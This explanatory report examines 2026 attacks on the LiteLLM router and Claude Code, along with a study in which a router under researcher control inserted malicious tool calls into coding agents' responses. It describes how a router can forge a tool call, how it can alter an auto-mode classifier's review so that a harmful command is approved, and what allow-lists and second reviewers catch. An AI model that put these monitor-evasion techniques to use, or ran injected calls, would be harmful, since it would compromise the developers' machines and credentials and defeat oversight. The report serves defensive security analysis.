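A developer who avoids unknown resellers can still receive altered output. Many companies run the open-source router LiteLLM on their own servers, and in 2026 attackers twice got credential-stealing code into its releases. Researchers showed that someone who takes over a LiteLLM router can insert a tool call that Claude Code then runs. A flaw in Claude Code itself let a repository's settings redirect the agent's traffic to an attacker's server. Of these cases, only the researchers' demonstration is reported to have changed a model's response.

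### The March 2026 package compromise

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy to check its code. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses that let the problem spread. The build system did not require a specific version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. Trivy could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

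Help Net Security's summary of the April router survey gives a different cause, dependency confusion, in which a build tool fetches an outsider's package instead of an internal one. LiteLLM's explanation is probably right, since PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the uploads to a credential exposed through Trivy.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 carried malicious code in the file that runs the router. Version 1.82.8 added a second file, which ran the code whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys developers use to log in to servers, and sent them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the code tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and could install a backdoor that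 fetched more programs.

LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC on March 24. PyPI says it lasted 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The longer figure fits the download count better, because people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which comes to only 68,000 installs in 40 minutes. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems.

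Many of those affected had not chosen the new version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs fetch the newest release, and some projects install LiteLLM only because another package needs it. Companies running the official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the router, were not affected because the image specifies exact package versions.

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its credentials and brought in Google's Mandiant security team to investigate. It published a clean version, 1.83.0, on March 30 from a rebuilt release system. But the stolen data remained in circulation. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analyzed a 153-gigabyte archive from the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco.

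Investigators documented theft, and none of these accounts reports an altered response. Help Net Security's April article notes that the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems, which means it could have changed them. The backdoor could also have fetched a program to do so later.

### The October 2026 release

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on October 21 attackers used its own release system to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. This version stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely.

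LiteLLM first suspected a recently patched vulnerability but later traced the attack to a key it had failed to revoke. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarizes the project's analysis. In May, a file containing the master key to one of LiteLLM's experimental deployments ended up in a public repository. The team flagged the exposed keys, but nobody revoked the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the deployment and extract a token that gave control of all the project's repositories. The attacker then obtained tokens belonging to two engineers.

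An earlier safeguard might have stopped the release. LiteLLM had required approval from an account tied to a particular device, but shortly before the attack it relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

The package was on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Official Docker images, including those labeled latest and stable, also carried the malicious code, which exposed the users who had escaped in March. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. As in March, the published accounts describe theft and report no altered responses.

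Checking where the release came from would have offered little protection. After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images so that users could confirm the project had produced them, but in October the project's own system signed the malicious release. The security firm Socket found a clue in the build records, which listed a source repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen, though few users would look there.

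Delaying the installation of new releases would have worked better. PyPI recommends that developers set their package installers to ignore releases newer than, for example, three days. Both malicious PyPI releases were in quarantine within three hours. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a tool that scans for known vulnerabilities.

Stolen credentials can also lead to altered output. The March malware searched environment variables, where a LiteLLM server may keep its master key. That key gives administrative control of the router.

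### Taking over a router through an account

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (June 11, 2026) shows what someone with that control can do. The researchers ran Claude Code in auto mode, sent its traffic through a LiteLLM router, and then took over the router. The developer typed only "hello". The provider returned an ordinary response, but the router replaced it with a tool call that the model had not produced. Claude Code ran the call, which gave the researchers remote access to the developer's machine.

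Auto mode reviewed the call, but the review went through the same router, which altered the material so that the action appeared to be allowed. Withholding the model's explanations from the classifier does not protect against this if a router can change what the classifier receives. Obsidian's demonstration predates the classifier's reported move to the server in September, which may have closed this gap.

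The demonstration shows that this kind of takeover is possible, but a single staged session can't establish how often it would succeed. Obsidian also sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the danger. Claude Code enforces its deny rules locally, without consulting a model, so a router could not have changed their results in the same way.

#### The access it required

Obsidian found three vulnerabilities in LiteLLM that together let anyone with an ordinary account, the kind a company might give every developer, become an administrator and run code on the router's server. It rated the combination 9.9 out of 10 for severity. The vulnerabilities have since been fixed.

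Obsidian reported the flaws to LiteLLM's maintainers on February 19. Five days later, they restricted one of the affected features to administrators, but as of April 1 they had not answered Obsidian's request to confirm that they had received the report. They fixed the remaining problems during April, and version 1.83.14, released on April 25, was the first to contain every fix.

The fixes make it harder to become an administrator but don't limit what an administrator can do. LiteLLM still lets administrators connect tools that run as programs on the server, which Obsidian calls a trade-off rather than a bug. Obsidian found the same capability in the later version 1.88.0 and advises companies to treat an administrator account as equivalent to control of the machine. A dishonest administrator, or an outsider with an administrator's password, could therefore alter responses without exploiting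 any flaw.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway* (2026) reports two other flaws, which the security company Check Point described in October. Either could let any account holder gain administrative access to a router running a version older than 1.83.9. LiteLLM (2026) also disclosed a flaw that could expose protected management functions to people without an account, though only under three specific conditions. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.84.0, which came after the release that closed Obsidian's three vulnerabilities.

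LiteLLM has responded by commissioning an outside audit and paying researchers who report serious flaws. It has also announced that it will distribute fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities through a private registry before releasing them publicly, because attackers can use a public patch to work out how to exploit the flaw. Users without access to the registry will have to wait longer for these fixes.

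### A repository that redirected Claude Code

Before version 2.0.65 of Claude Code, a settings file in a repository could change the address to which Claude Code sent requests for anyone who opened the repository. An attacker could exploit this flaw without access to a router.

Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a newly opened repository. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, explains that the agent read the settings and began sending requests before asking. Those requests could carry the user's API key to a server controlled by the repository's author, even if the user then declined to trust the repository.

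The entry describes a leak of data, including keys, but does not mention altered responses. In principle, a server that receives an agent's requests can also answer them, which would give its operator the same power as a hostile router.

Check Point discovered the flaw. In *Caught in the Hook*, its researchers Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) also found that malicious project settings could make Claude Code run shell commands, partly through hooks. Because hooks are code, a hook from a stranger's repository is another way to run a command on the developer's machine.

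According to Intelligibberish's *Clone a Repo, Lose Your API Keys* (2026), Check Point reported the redirection flaw on October 28, 2025, Anthropic finished patching it on December 28, and Check Point published its findings on February 25, 2026. Users with automatic updates received the fix, while others had to install version 2.0.65 or later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as medium. MITRE's entry recorded no exploitation as of January 21, but that was five weeks before the findings were public.

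### Who had control and what the developer could see

| Event | Who gained control | Could the developer have noticed? | Did a permission prompt stand in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases | Attackers with stolen release credentials | In March, some machines crashed; in October, there was little to see | No, the malware ran outside the agent's permission system |
| Takeover of a LiteLLM router | An ordinary account holder before the fixes, an administrator since | Only from the inserted call or its effects | Auto mode reviewed the call, but the router had altered the review |
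| CVE-2026-21852 | The author of a malicious repository | By reading the settings before opening the repository | The trust prompt appeared too late |

The March malware was discovered partly because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that without this bug the theft could have continued unnoticed. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that the package crashed inside Cursor, and that the researcher Callum McMahon found no matching release in the project's official repository.

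A developer whose company runs the router would have had less evidence of the compromise, because the malicious package would be on the company's server and the developer's machine might show nothing unusual. Even the administrators could miss a takeover like the one Obsidian demonstrated, because LiteLLM can load code that changes every response without listing it in the administrative console. Obsidian therefore advises administrators to inspect the configuration file and verify the installed code.

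Even if a coding agent had installed the malicious packages, a permission prompt would have been of limited use. It would have shown a request to install LiteLLM, a well-known package that the project might need. Unlike the name of the date library in the earlier example, this name would not have looked out of place, and the prompt would not have shown what the new version contained.

In the router takeover, by contrast, the inserted call did reach Claude Code's permission system. In Manual mode, Claude Code would normally have asked the developer to approve the shell command, and that request should have looked suspicious after a one-word greeting. Obsidian did not test that mode. The same command would also be easier to overlook during a long repair.

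## A July 2026 experiment that gave four coding agents altered output

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a permission system stops a tool call that a router has inserted. They gave Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode ordinary programming tasks and altered one response in each run so that it contained a harmful call. The defense success rate, meaning the share of these calls that an agent denied before running them, was 0 percent for every agent, level of alteration, model and permission mode in the test.

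The result is less sweeping than it looks because most of the conditions used settings that approve everything, so there was no permission check to fail. Plan mode, auto mode and auto-review do include a check, so their scores are more informative. But there are reasons to doubt that Claude Code's checks were working as Anthropic documents them.

### How the experiment isolated one change

A coding agent given the same task twice will usually act differently, for example by reading different files or choosing a different command. Comparing an altered session with a fresh ordinary one would therefore mix the effect of the alteration with chance. Fu and colleagues built a framework called SIDEL to separate the two. It places a router controlled by the researchers between the agent and the model, and runs each agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the project.

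The router has three modes of operation:

1. It forwards requests to the real model and records each response, which produces a complete ordinary session.
2. It replays the recording. The agent still runs commands and edits files, but the responses it receives are the recorded ones.
3. It replays the recording again and alters the response on a chosen turn.

In the notation used earlier, $\tilde{r}$ is the response that the agent receives and $\rho$ is whatever the router does to it. If $\hat{r}_t$ is the recorded response for turn $t$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of turns to alter, the agent receives

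$$\tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} \hat{r}_t & \text{if } t \notin \mathcal{I} \\ \rho(q_t, h_t, \hat{r}_t) & \text{if } t \in \mathcal{I} \end{cases}$$

Each run had one injection, on a turn drawn from the first 15. For example, the recorded model might run a test suite on turn 4, while the altered version installs the date library instead. If the install happens in the third mode but not in the second, the alteration caused it.

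SIDEL keeps the response the model produced, the response the agent received and the resulting change to the repository. The April survey of routers had no original response for comparison, so tampering had to be inferred from its effects.

### Four levels of alteration and 400 malicious calls

The researchers altered responses in four ways, which they rank from least to most subtle. A developer watching the session would see the following:

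- **Level 1:** a different response in place of the model's own, containing only the inserted call.
- **Level 2:** the model's explanation and original call, followed by an extra call that the explanation doesn't mention.
- **Level 3:** the inserted call with an explanation rewritten to fit it.
- **Level 4:** a newly generated response that leads into the inserted call, with no obvious join between old and new text.

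Responses at the fourth level were not especially convincing. Fu and colleagues had a judge model rate 12 such responses for how naturally they continued the task, on a scale from 20 to 100. The average was 53.7 at the setting used in the experiment. Relevance to the task scored 2.0 out of 5. An attentive developer might have found some of these responses odd, though the scores don't measure detection because the judge was not checking for harmful actions.

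The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, introducing bugs, leaking private data, and tampering with the packages a project depends on. Of these, 277 are shell commands, 74 create a file and 49 edit one. Each call comes with a sentence that makes it sound routine. One such sentence describes credential theft as a security audit, and another describes a new file with a timing bug as a simple cache.

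The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from GitHub projects with tests to check the repair. The study used three of them. Running all 400 calls on each task gives 1,200 runs per condition, so the score for a condition is

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{\text{malicious calls denied}}{1{,}200}$$

One task was to fix a bug in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code, which made it report an error where none existed. In the run that Fu and colleagues describe in detail, the agent made a plan, read the code for the faulty rule and looked through the related tests. On the fourth turn, the altered response contained a command to download a script from the internet and run it. The agent executed the command without any review, although it had nothing to do with the bug. The rest of the session still looked like plausible debugging.

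### No denials in any condition

The main comparisons were as follows:

| What varied | What the study compared | Permission setting | Defense success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and level of alteration | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode at all four levels | The closest each agent has to full autonomy | 0% in all 16 combinations |
| Permission mode | Claude Code in `plan`, `acceptEdits`, `auto` and `bypassPermissions` | As listed | 0% in each |
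| Model behind Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus | `bypassPermissions` | 0% in each |

Auto-review denied none of the calls either.

The alterations also had little effect on task completion. In Claude Code, the completion rate fell by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer who checked only whether the agent had fixed the bug would usually have seen nothing wrong.

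The drop may be small partly because the experiment replayed recorded responses. Under the formula above, every unaltered turn returns its recorded response, so the agent can still carry out a repair that the model worked out before any tampering. In a live session, the model would receive the results of the inserted command and might change course or report something unexpected to the developer. The change in the number of turns also varied by model, which suggests that some runs did not follow their recordings exactly. The figures are better evidence that a task can succeed despite tampering than of how often it would.

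Response times don't reliably show that output has been altered. Claude Code's average turn took 13.6 seconds at level 1 and 45.1 seconds at level 3, where the alterations were more elaborate, but OpenCode's average fell from 151.9 to 60.8 seconds. A developer also wouldn't know how long the same turn would have taken with unaltered output.

### A reviewer behind the same router

Fu and colleagues give different explanations for the results with plan mode and with the built-in reviewers. Plan mode is supposed to let Claude Code explore a project without changing it. According to the paper, that limit was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the agent enforced it. The router inserted the harmful call after the model had responded, so the instruction could not prevent the call even if the model followed it.

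In auto mode, Claude Code asks a second model, the classifier, to review the call, but that request also goes through the router. Suppose the router has replaced a test run with an install of the date library. When Claude Code asks the classifier whether to allow the install, the router could change the request so that the classifier reviews the harmless test run instead, or it could change the classifier's answer on the way back. Either way, the install would run even if the classifier made no mistake.

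A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the router could still alter its reviews. Any reviewer, from any company, has this weakness if the agent reaches it through the same router. Obsidian Security's June demonstration, described earlier, showed a router altering a review in a single session with auto mode.

Other results in the paper support this explanation indirectly. Fu and colleagues also tested added reviewers that connected directly to their providers, and these denied 39 to 64 percent of the malicious calls. These reviewers used the same four models that the study placed behind Claude Code, so a built-in review that reached one of them intact should have stopped at least some calls. Zero denials in 1,200 runs suggests that the router altered the review, that it never took place, or that something overrode it, and not just that the reviewer was weak.

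Even an intact review in auto mode would not have covered every call. Auto mode approves most file changes inside the project without running the classifier, and 123 of the 400 calls create or edit files. If all 123 involved only ordinary project files, a perfect classifier could have denied at most 277 calls, or 69 percent.

The agent could send its reviews to the provider by a separate route. According to Anthropic, Claude Code already does this for the minor check of whether fast mode is available, contacting Anthropic's server directly even if a gateway handles its other traffic. A direct review would stop a router from rewriting the question or the verdict, but the reviewer still wouldn't know which call the model had originally produced.

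### Which zeros are evidence about permission checks

The developer turned the checks off in `bypassPermissions` mode, so a harmful command that ran in that mode did not get past a check. The same applies to the comparison of all four agents, because each was in its most autonomous setting.

The comparison of models also adds little, because the router inserted the call after the model had finished its response, and `bypassPermissions` let it run. Switching from DeepSeek to Kimi could hardly have changed whether Claude Code denied the call.

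The April survey showed that altered calls reach agents in a valid form, and SIDEL shows that four agents then execute them. An origin check could have caught the alteration even with every approval prompt turned off.

It is less certain how many developers use the most autonomous settings. Fu and colleagues state that most users run coding agents this way. Anthropic reports a much smaller share for its own product, with 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions starting in `bypassPermissions` mode. However, 62 percent of users had used that mode at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. The 0 percent result applies directly to sessions that start with the checks off.

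#### The modes the study left out

Fu and colleagues refer to Claude Code's four native permission modes, but Anthropic's documentation lists six. The study left out Manual and `dontAsk`, the modes in which an inserted command should be least likely to run.

The documented rules suggest that `dontAsk` would have scored well above zero. It permits a shell command only if the command is read-only or an allow rule or hook approves it. Few of the 277 malicious commands are likely to qualify unless the developer's rules are very broad. Claude Code applies these rules on the developer's machine, so they don't depend on the router returning unaltered output. The finding that permission modes don't improve resistance therefore shouldn't be extended from the four modes in the study to the other two.

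Manual mode is harder to predict because the outcome depends on a person. *Router-Side Injection* (2026), a blog post about the study for Codex users, recommends human approval, saying it catches injected calls that automated checks miss. The experiment provides no evidence for this because no one was there to approve or refuse calls. In Anthropic's controlled test, described earlier, most developers approved a plainly dangerous command. The blog post also says Codex's `on-request` setting asks before every file write and shell command, but according to OpenAI's own guide, edits and routine commands in the workspace can run without approval.

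#### An unexpected result in `acceptEdits` mode

The score for `acceptEdits` is hard to reconcile with its documented behavior, which still requires the developer's permission for most shell commands. Anthropic (2026) tightened the mode further in early June, when Claude Code began requiring permission to write to files that can run code, such as shell startup files.

With 277 shell commands among the 400 calls, `acceptEdits` should have produced many prompts. If the automated experiment refused them, the defense success rate would go up, and if it approved them, the mode would behave much like `bypassPermissions`. A rate of exactly zero fits automatic approval better. The score would then describe what happens when prompts are approved automatically, not when a developer reads them.

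### Whether auto mode was running as designed

Auto mode did not officially support any of the models in the study. Fu and colleagues paired Claude Code with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen), using DeepSeek-V4-Pro by default. Anthropic has only ever listed its own models as compatible. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reported at the launch in March that the feature required newer Claude models and excluded third-party platforms. When Anthropic extended auto mode to three outside cloud services in June, it supported only Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on them.

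Claude Code does enforce the list. The Japanese cloud company Classmethod tried several models through Amazon's service, and its *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* reports that the auto mode option appeared for only some of them.

According to documentation from September, a session that requests auto mode with an unsupported model starts in Manual mode. Anthropic also says that Claude Code denies an action when the classifier gives an unreadable answer. Neither situation should lead to every call being approved, unless something in the experiment answered the prompts automatically.

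Auto mode could still have started if Claude Code's settings named a supported model, because Claude Code identifies the model by that name. A router can accept a request for a Claude model and send it to DeepSeek. Such a router might also have sent the classifier's requests to DeepSeek. Anthropic's classifier is a Claude model, so the experiment would then have tested auto mode's procedure with DeepSeek as the reviewer instead of Claude.

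The 0 percent score for auto mode therefore has several possible explanations. The router may have interfered with the review, as Fu and colleagues suggest. Claude Code may have fallen back to Manual mode and received automatic approvals, or an unsuitable model may have done the review. A working classifier that saw the real download command in the SQLFluff example should have blocked it easily, because running code fetched from the internet is one of the first items on auto mode's list of actions to block.

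Repeating the experiment with one of the supported Claude models would narrow this down, especially if the researchers recorded the review request at both ends, as SIDEL does for ordinary responses. They could then tell whether the classifier had approved the harmful call or had never seen it.

#### Auto mode since July

The classifier reportedly moved to the server in September, after the study first appeared. This could help if the agent runs only the call that the server reviewed, but it would help much less if the router could replace the call after the review.

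Until November 6, Claude Code fell back to its built-in classifier when the server couldn't check a call in a session behind a gateway. Anthropic then changed it to ask the developer or deny the call, although a setting restores the old behavior. A router should therefore no longer get an automatic approval just by preventing the server from reviewing a call. The change does not by itself protect a verdict that travels back through the router, and the July experiment can't show how the new design would perform.

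### How plan mode has changed

Until version 2.1.212, released on July 16, a bug let plan mode run shell commands that changed or deleted files without asking for permission (Ishikawa, 2026, *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates*). At least some of the original runs may have used a version with this bug, since the paper had appeared by July 29 and cites web pages that the researchers accessed on June 30.

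The bug can't explain the whole result, because it affected shell commands and 123 of the malicious calls used the separate tools for creating and editing files. A better candidate is how Claude Code treats sessions that a developer starts with `bypassPermissions` available. Anthropic states in its September documentation that plan mode's blocks don't apply in such sessions, even after the developer switches to plan mode. The model still receives an instruction not to edit anything, but an edit or command that arrives anyway will normally run without a prompt. This is very close to the behavior Fu and colleagues describe. An automated test could easily have started its sessions that way, because that avoids interruptions.

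In other sessions, Claude Code itself now blocks edits until the developer approves a plan. For about a week of releases after the July fix, it also prompted the developer about every shell command that was not read-only. Current versions send those commands to the classifier if auto mode is available, as Anthropic documents, and otherwise prompt the developer.

If plan mode's block on edits works as documented, Claude Code should now deny the 123 calls that create or change files, however the router alters the model's explanation. That alone would bring plan mode's defense success rate to about 31 percent. The other 277 calls would depend on the classifier or the developer, and a classifier reached through the router could still be exposed to tampering. A developer who starts the session with `bypassPermissions` available would lose the block on edits.

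### Denials, harm and the size of the test

The defense success rate counts only calls that an agent refuses to run, so it leaves out harm that a sandbox prevents afterward. Suppose an altered response contains a command to send a file to an outside server, and Codex runs that command in a sandbox with no network access. The command fails, but the call still counts as a failure of the defense because Codex did not refuse it.

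Conversely, a denial doesn't show how much damage the call would have done. The dataset labels 211 of its calls critical, 138 high and 51 medium in severity, but the score counts them equally. A safeguard that stopped all the critical calls and no others would score 53 percent, while one that stopped only the high and medium ones would score 47 percent.

*Router-Side Injection* recommends keeping Codex's sandbox on and keeping passwords out of the environment that commands can read. Both measures could limit the damage from an inserted command. The study's main comparison can't show by how much, because it ran each agent in its most autonomous setting, which in Codex removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

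The 1,200 runs per condition also covered only three tasks, and the researchers ran each combination of task and malicious call just once because complete agent runs are expensive. If the runs were independent, zero denials in 1,200 would mean that the true denial rate was very likely below 0.3 percent. But they share three recorded sessions, so they provide much less information about other projects, longer tasks or different settings.

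More repetitions would have made little difference where the setting approves everything, because the outcome is practically fixed. They would matter more in auto mode and auto-review, where a reviewing model can give different results for the same call. Fu and colleagues describe their rates as specific to the configurations they tested and expect that stricter controls could produce different ones.

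## Allow-lists and second reviewers tested on altered output

A developer who keeps using a router can add a filter on their own machine that checks each tool call before the agent runs it. Researchers have tested several such filters on altered output, including allow-lists of domains and packages, second models that review each call, and detectors for suspicious text. These filters check the content of a call, so they may block one that looks dangerous, but they can't verify whether the model produced it.

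Detection rates range from 100 percent to zero, mainly because the tests used different kinds of malicious calls. Allow-lists did very well against suspicious downloads and installs but missed most of a broader set of attacks. Detectors caught few or none of the changes to ordinary-looking code.

### Two filters added to Claude Code

In the July experiment, Fu and colleagues also tested how far two kinds of filter would raise Claude Code's defense success rate above zero. They ran Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode, so nothing else would have blocked an inserted call. They reused the 400 malicious calls, three tasks and four levels of alteration, with 1,200 runs at each level.

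One filter used an allow-list. It extracted the domains from web addresses in a command and the package names from install commands, and permitted the call only if all of them were on the list. This check takes almost no time and involves no model.

The other filter was a reviewing model. It received a short summary of the task, the most recent tool calls and the pending call, and judged what the pending call would do. The review had two stages, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode. The reviewer connected directly to its provider, so the router could not change its input or output.

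The table shows the defense success rate at each level of alteration, from crudely replacing the whole response (level 1) to generating a new response with no obvious join (level 4). The last column, explained below, is about harmless calls.

| Filter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Wrong-block ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7–43.9% |
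| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21.1–25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 14.9–20.4% |

The reviewers usually did better than the allow-list, but even in the best result, more than a third of the malicious calls got through. At levels 2 to 4, no reviewer stopped much more than half of them. None of the four reviewers is a Claude model, so these figures don't show how well auto mode's classifier would do over a direct connection.

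### Harmless calls that the filters blocked

A filter can raise its defense success rate simply by blocking more of everything. Fu and colleagues therefore also report the wrong-block ratio (WBR), which is the share of blocked calls that were harmless:

$$\text{WBR} = \frac{\text{harmless calls denied}}{\text{harmless calls denied} + \text{malicious calls denied}}$$

At level 1, the allow-list denied 419 of the 1,200 malicious calls, a defense success rate of 34.9 percent. It also denied 231 harmless calls, for a wrong-block ratio of 35.5 percent of the 650 blocked calls.

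The 35.5 percent is the share of blocked calls that were harmless. It is not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless calls that were blocked and can't be calculated without knowing how many harmless calls the list allowed. The wrong-block ratio also changes with the number of malicious calls caught. At level 2, the list blocked almost as many harmless calls as before (224), but the ratio fell to 29.7 percent because the list caught more malicious ones. For a developer whose router never tampers, every blocked call is harmless, so the ratio is 100 percent even if the list rarely blocks anything.

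The 231 harmless calls amount to about one interruption in every five runs. At level 3, Kimi blocked 582 harmless calls, or nearly one in every two runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked only 74. The two models blocked almost the same number of malicious calls, 513 for Kimi and 498 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a developer would get similar protection from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with about an eighth of the interruptions. Longer sessions could bring more interruptions, because the study stopped each run after at most 25 turns.

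### What the allow-list covers

The allow-list checks only domains and package names. In the SQLFluff example, the inserted command downloads a script from a web address, so the list could block it if the domain were not listed. But another call in the dataset creates a file with a timing bug, and the list would not block that call because it doesn't fetch or install anything.

If the list examined only shell commands, as its description suggests, it could have denied at most 277 of the 400 malicious calls, or 69 percent. It denied about half that many at level 1. The malicious commands it missed presumably named no unlisted domain or package, in which case a shorter list would not have caught them.

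Fu and colleagues left Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode out of their comparison of permission modes partly because they thought it overlapped with this test. But `dontAsk` denies most commands that the developer has not approved in advance, while the study's allow-list permits any command that doesn't name something unlisted. The low scores here are therefore a poor guide to how `dontAsk` would perform with a short list of approved commands. Even on unaltered output, allow rules can permit more than their authors intended.

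### Why a fixed list had four different scores

The allow-list denied 419 malicious calls at level 1, 529 at level 2, 373 at level 3 and 369 at level 4, though it should have scored the same at every level. The levels change how the router presents a malicious call, but all four use the same 400 calls, and the list ignores the surrounding text. At level 4, the researchers even locked each call's arguments to the values in the dataset.

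The number of harmless calls the list blocked also varied, from 224 to 292. The study counts calls made before the injection as harmless, and those came from recorded responses in runs with a fixed random seed, so the list should have blocked the same ones each time. Something besides the wording of the altered response probably differed between the runs.

Fu and colleagues don't explain the variation, but there are several plausible causes:

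- Some runs may have timed out before the malicious call reached the list. This would lower the score, because the total stays at 1,200, and it would be likelier at levels 3 and 4, where the router needs time to write new text.
- A level 2 response contains the model's own call as well as the inserted one. If the list rejected the whole response because of the model's call, the study may have counted the inserted call as denied too.
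- The rewriting at level 3 may have changed some of the commands themselves.

Checking the experiment's logs could probably settle which of these happened. A gap of 13 percentage points between levels doesn't prove that subtler alterations are harder to stop, because the allow-list produced a gap that large even though its rules don't take subtlety into account. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell by almost 25 points between levels 1 and 4, so the presentation may have had some effect on that reviewer, but Kimi did better at level 4 than at level 2. Small differences between reviewers also mean little, since each combination ran only once.

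### What the reviewers missed

Calls to Claude Code's editing tool never reached the reviewers. These made up 49 of the dataset's 400 malicious calls, so even a reviewer that caught every malicious call it received could have stopped only 351, or 87.75 percent. The edits were probably left out because Fu and colleagues modeled the review on auto mode, which also skips edits inside the project.

Edits were not sent to the reviewer, but this gap accounts for only part of the misses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best single result, denying 773 malicious calls at level 1 and missing 427. Across the three tasks, 147 of these misses were edits. The other 280 were shell commands and new files, which the review was supposed to cover. Sending edits to the reviewer could have prevented at most about a third of these misses.

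The four models disagreed more about new files than about shell commands. A quarter of the dataset is buggy code, and a timing bug in an otherwise sensible file is presumably harder to recognize than a command that sends a password file to an outside server. A bug can also be an honest mistake, so a reviewer that blocked all suspicious code would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

The wording of the calls may also have misled the reviewers. Shell calls in the dataset typically include a short description, and Anthropic withholds this description from auto mode's classifier. Fu and colleagues say their reviewers judged the full effect of a call and not its surface form, but they don't say whether the reviewers received the descriptions.

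A separate connection for the reviewer is also inconvenient for developers who chose a router to get around regional limits or high prices. But the reviewer could use a different provider. For example, a developer who reaches Claude through a reseller could connect directly to DeepSeek and pay DeepSeek only for the reviews.

Nobody has reported how an allow-list and a reviewer would perform together. At level 1, the combination would have denied at least the 64.4 percent that DeepSeek-V4-Pro denied alone. If neither filter covered edits, as seems likely, it could have denied at most 87.75 percent. The exact figure depends on how many calls both filters caught. The combination would also have blocked every harmless call that either filter blocked.

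### A policy gate that blocked every sample

In their April paper, Liu and colleagues tested three defenses that a developer can add without the provider's help: a policy gate, anomaly screening and an append-only log. The detailed results below come from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which draws on the paper's full text. The researchers generated all the samples themselves, so the rates do not describe the 428 routers in their survey.

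The policy gate works much like Fu and colleagues' allow-list. It denies shell commands that fetch something from an unlisted domain or install an unlisted package. The gate blocked all 500 samples in which a command had been altered and all 500 in which the package had been replaced. It also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands. All 10 fetched installers from unlisted mirror sites, which are alternative download servers.

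The paper is inconsistent about what the gate checks. One passage describes only a list of domains, but the version that blocked every replaced package also had a list of packages. According to the blog post, the package list is essential. The date library, for example, installs from the same public registry as any other JavaScript package, so a list of domains could not distinguish it from the packages the project needs.

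The same kind of rule scored 100 percent in one test and 31 to 44 percent in another. The gate was tested only on downloads and installs, which it was built to recognize. Fu and colleagues' dataset also contained bugs, file edits and commands that named no domain or package. Their result is a better guide to how well the rule works against varied attacks, although they chose the mix for balance, not to match what real routers do. All nine routers that injected code in the April survey changed commands or packages, as in the gate's test, but the survey counted no other kind of change.

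The perfect score also depended on an adversary who didn't plan around the gate. In a simple test where the adversary knew the rule, every sample got through. Liu and colleagues still consider the gate the strongest measure developers can adopt immediately, but they describe it as a coarse filter for obviously risky actions and don't expect it to stop an adversary who has prepared for it.

### Anomaly screening and logs

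Anomaly screening scores each delivered call by how unusual it looks, using features such as risky patterns in a shell command or random-looking text. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7 percent, it flagged 89.0 percent of the altered commands, but only 50.0 percent of the replaced packages and 50.9 percent of the samples that imitated a router tampering selectively.

When Liu and colleagues limited the screening's false alarms to 1 percent, about the same rate as the gate's, it caught 43.5 percent of the altered commands and almost none of the replaced packages. An install command for the wrong package looks much like one for the right package, so an anomaly score has little to detect.

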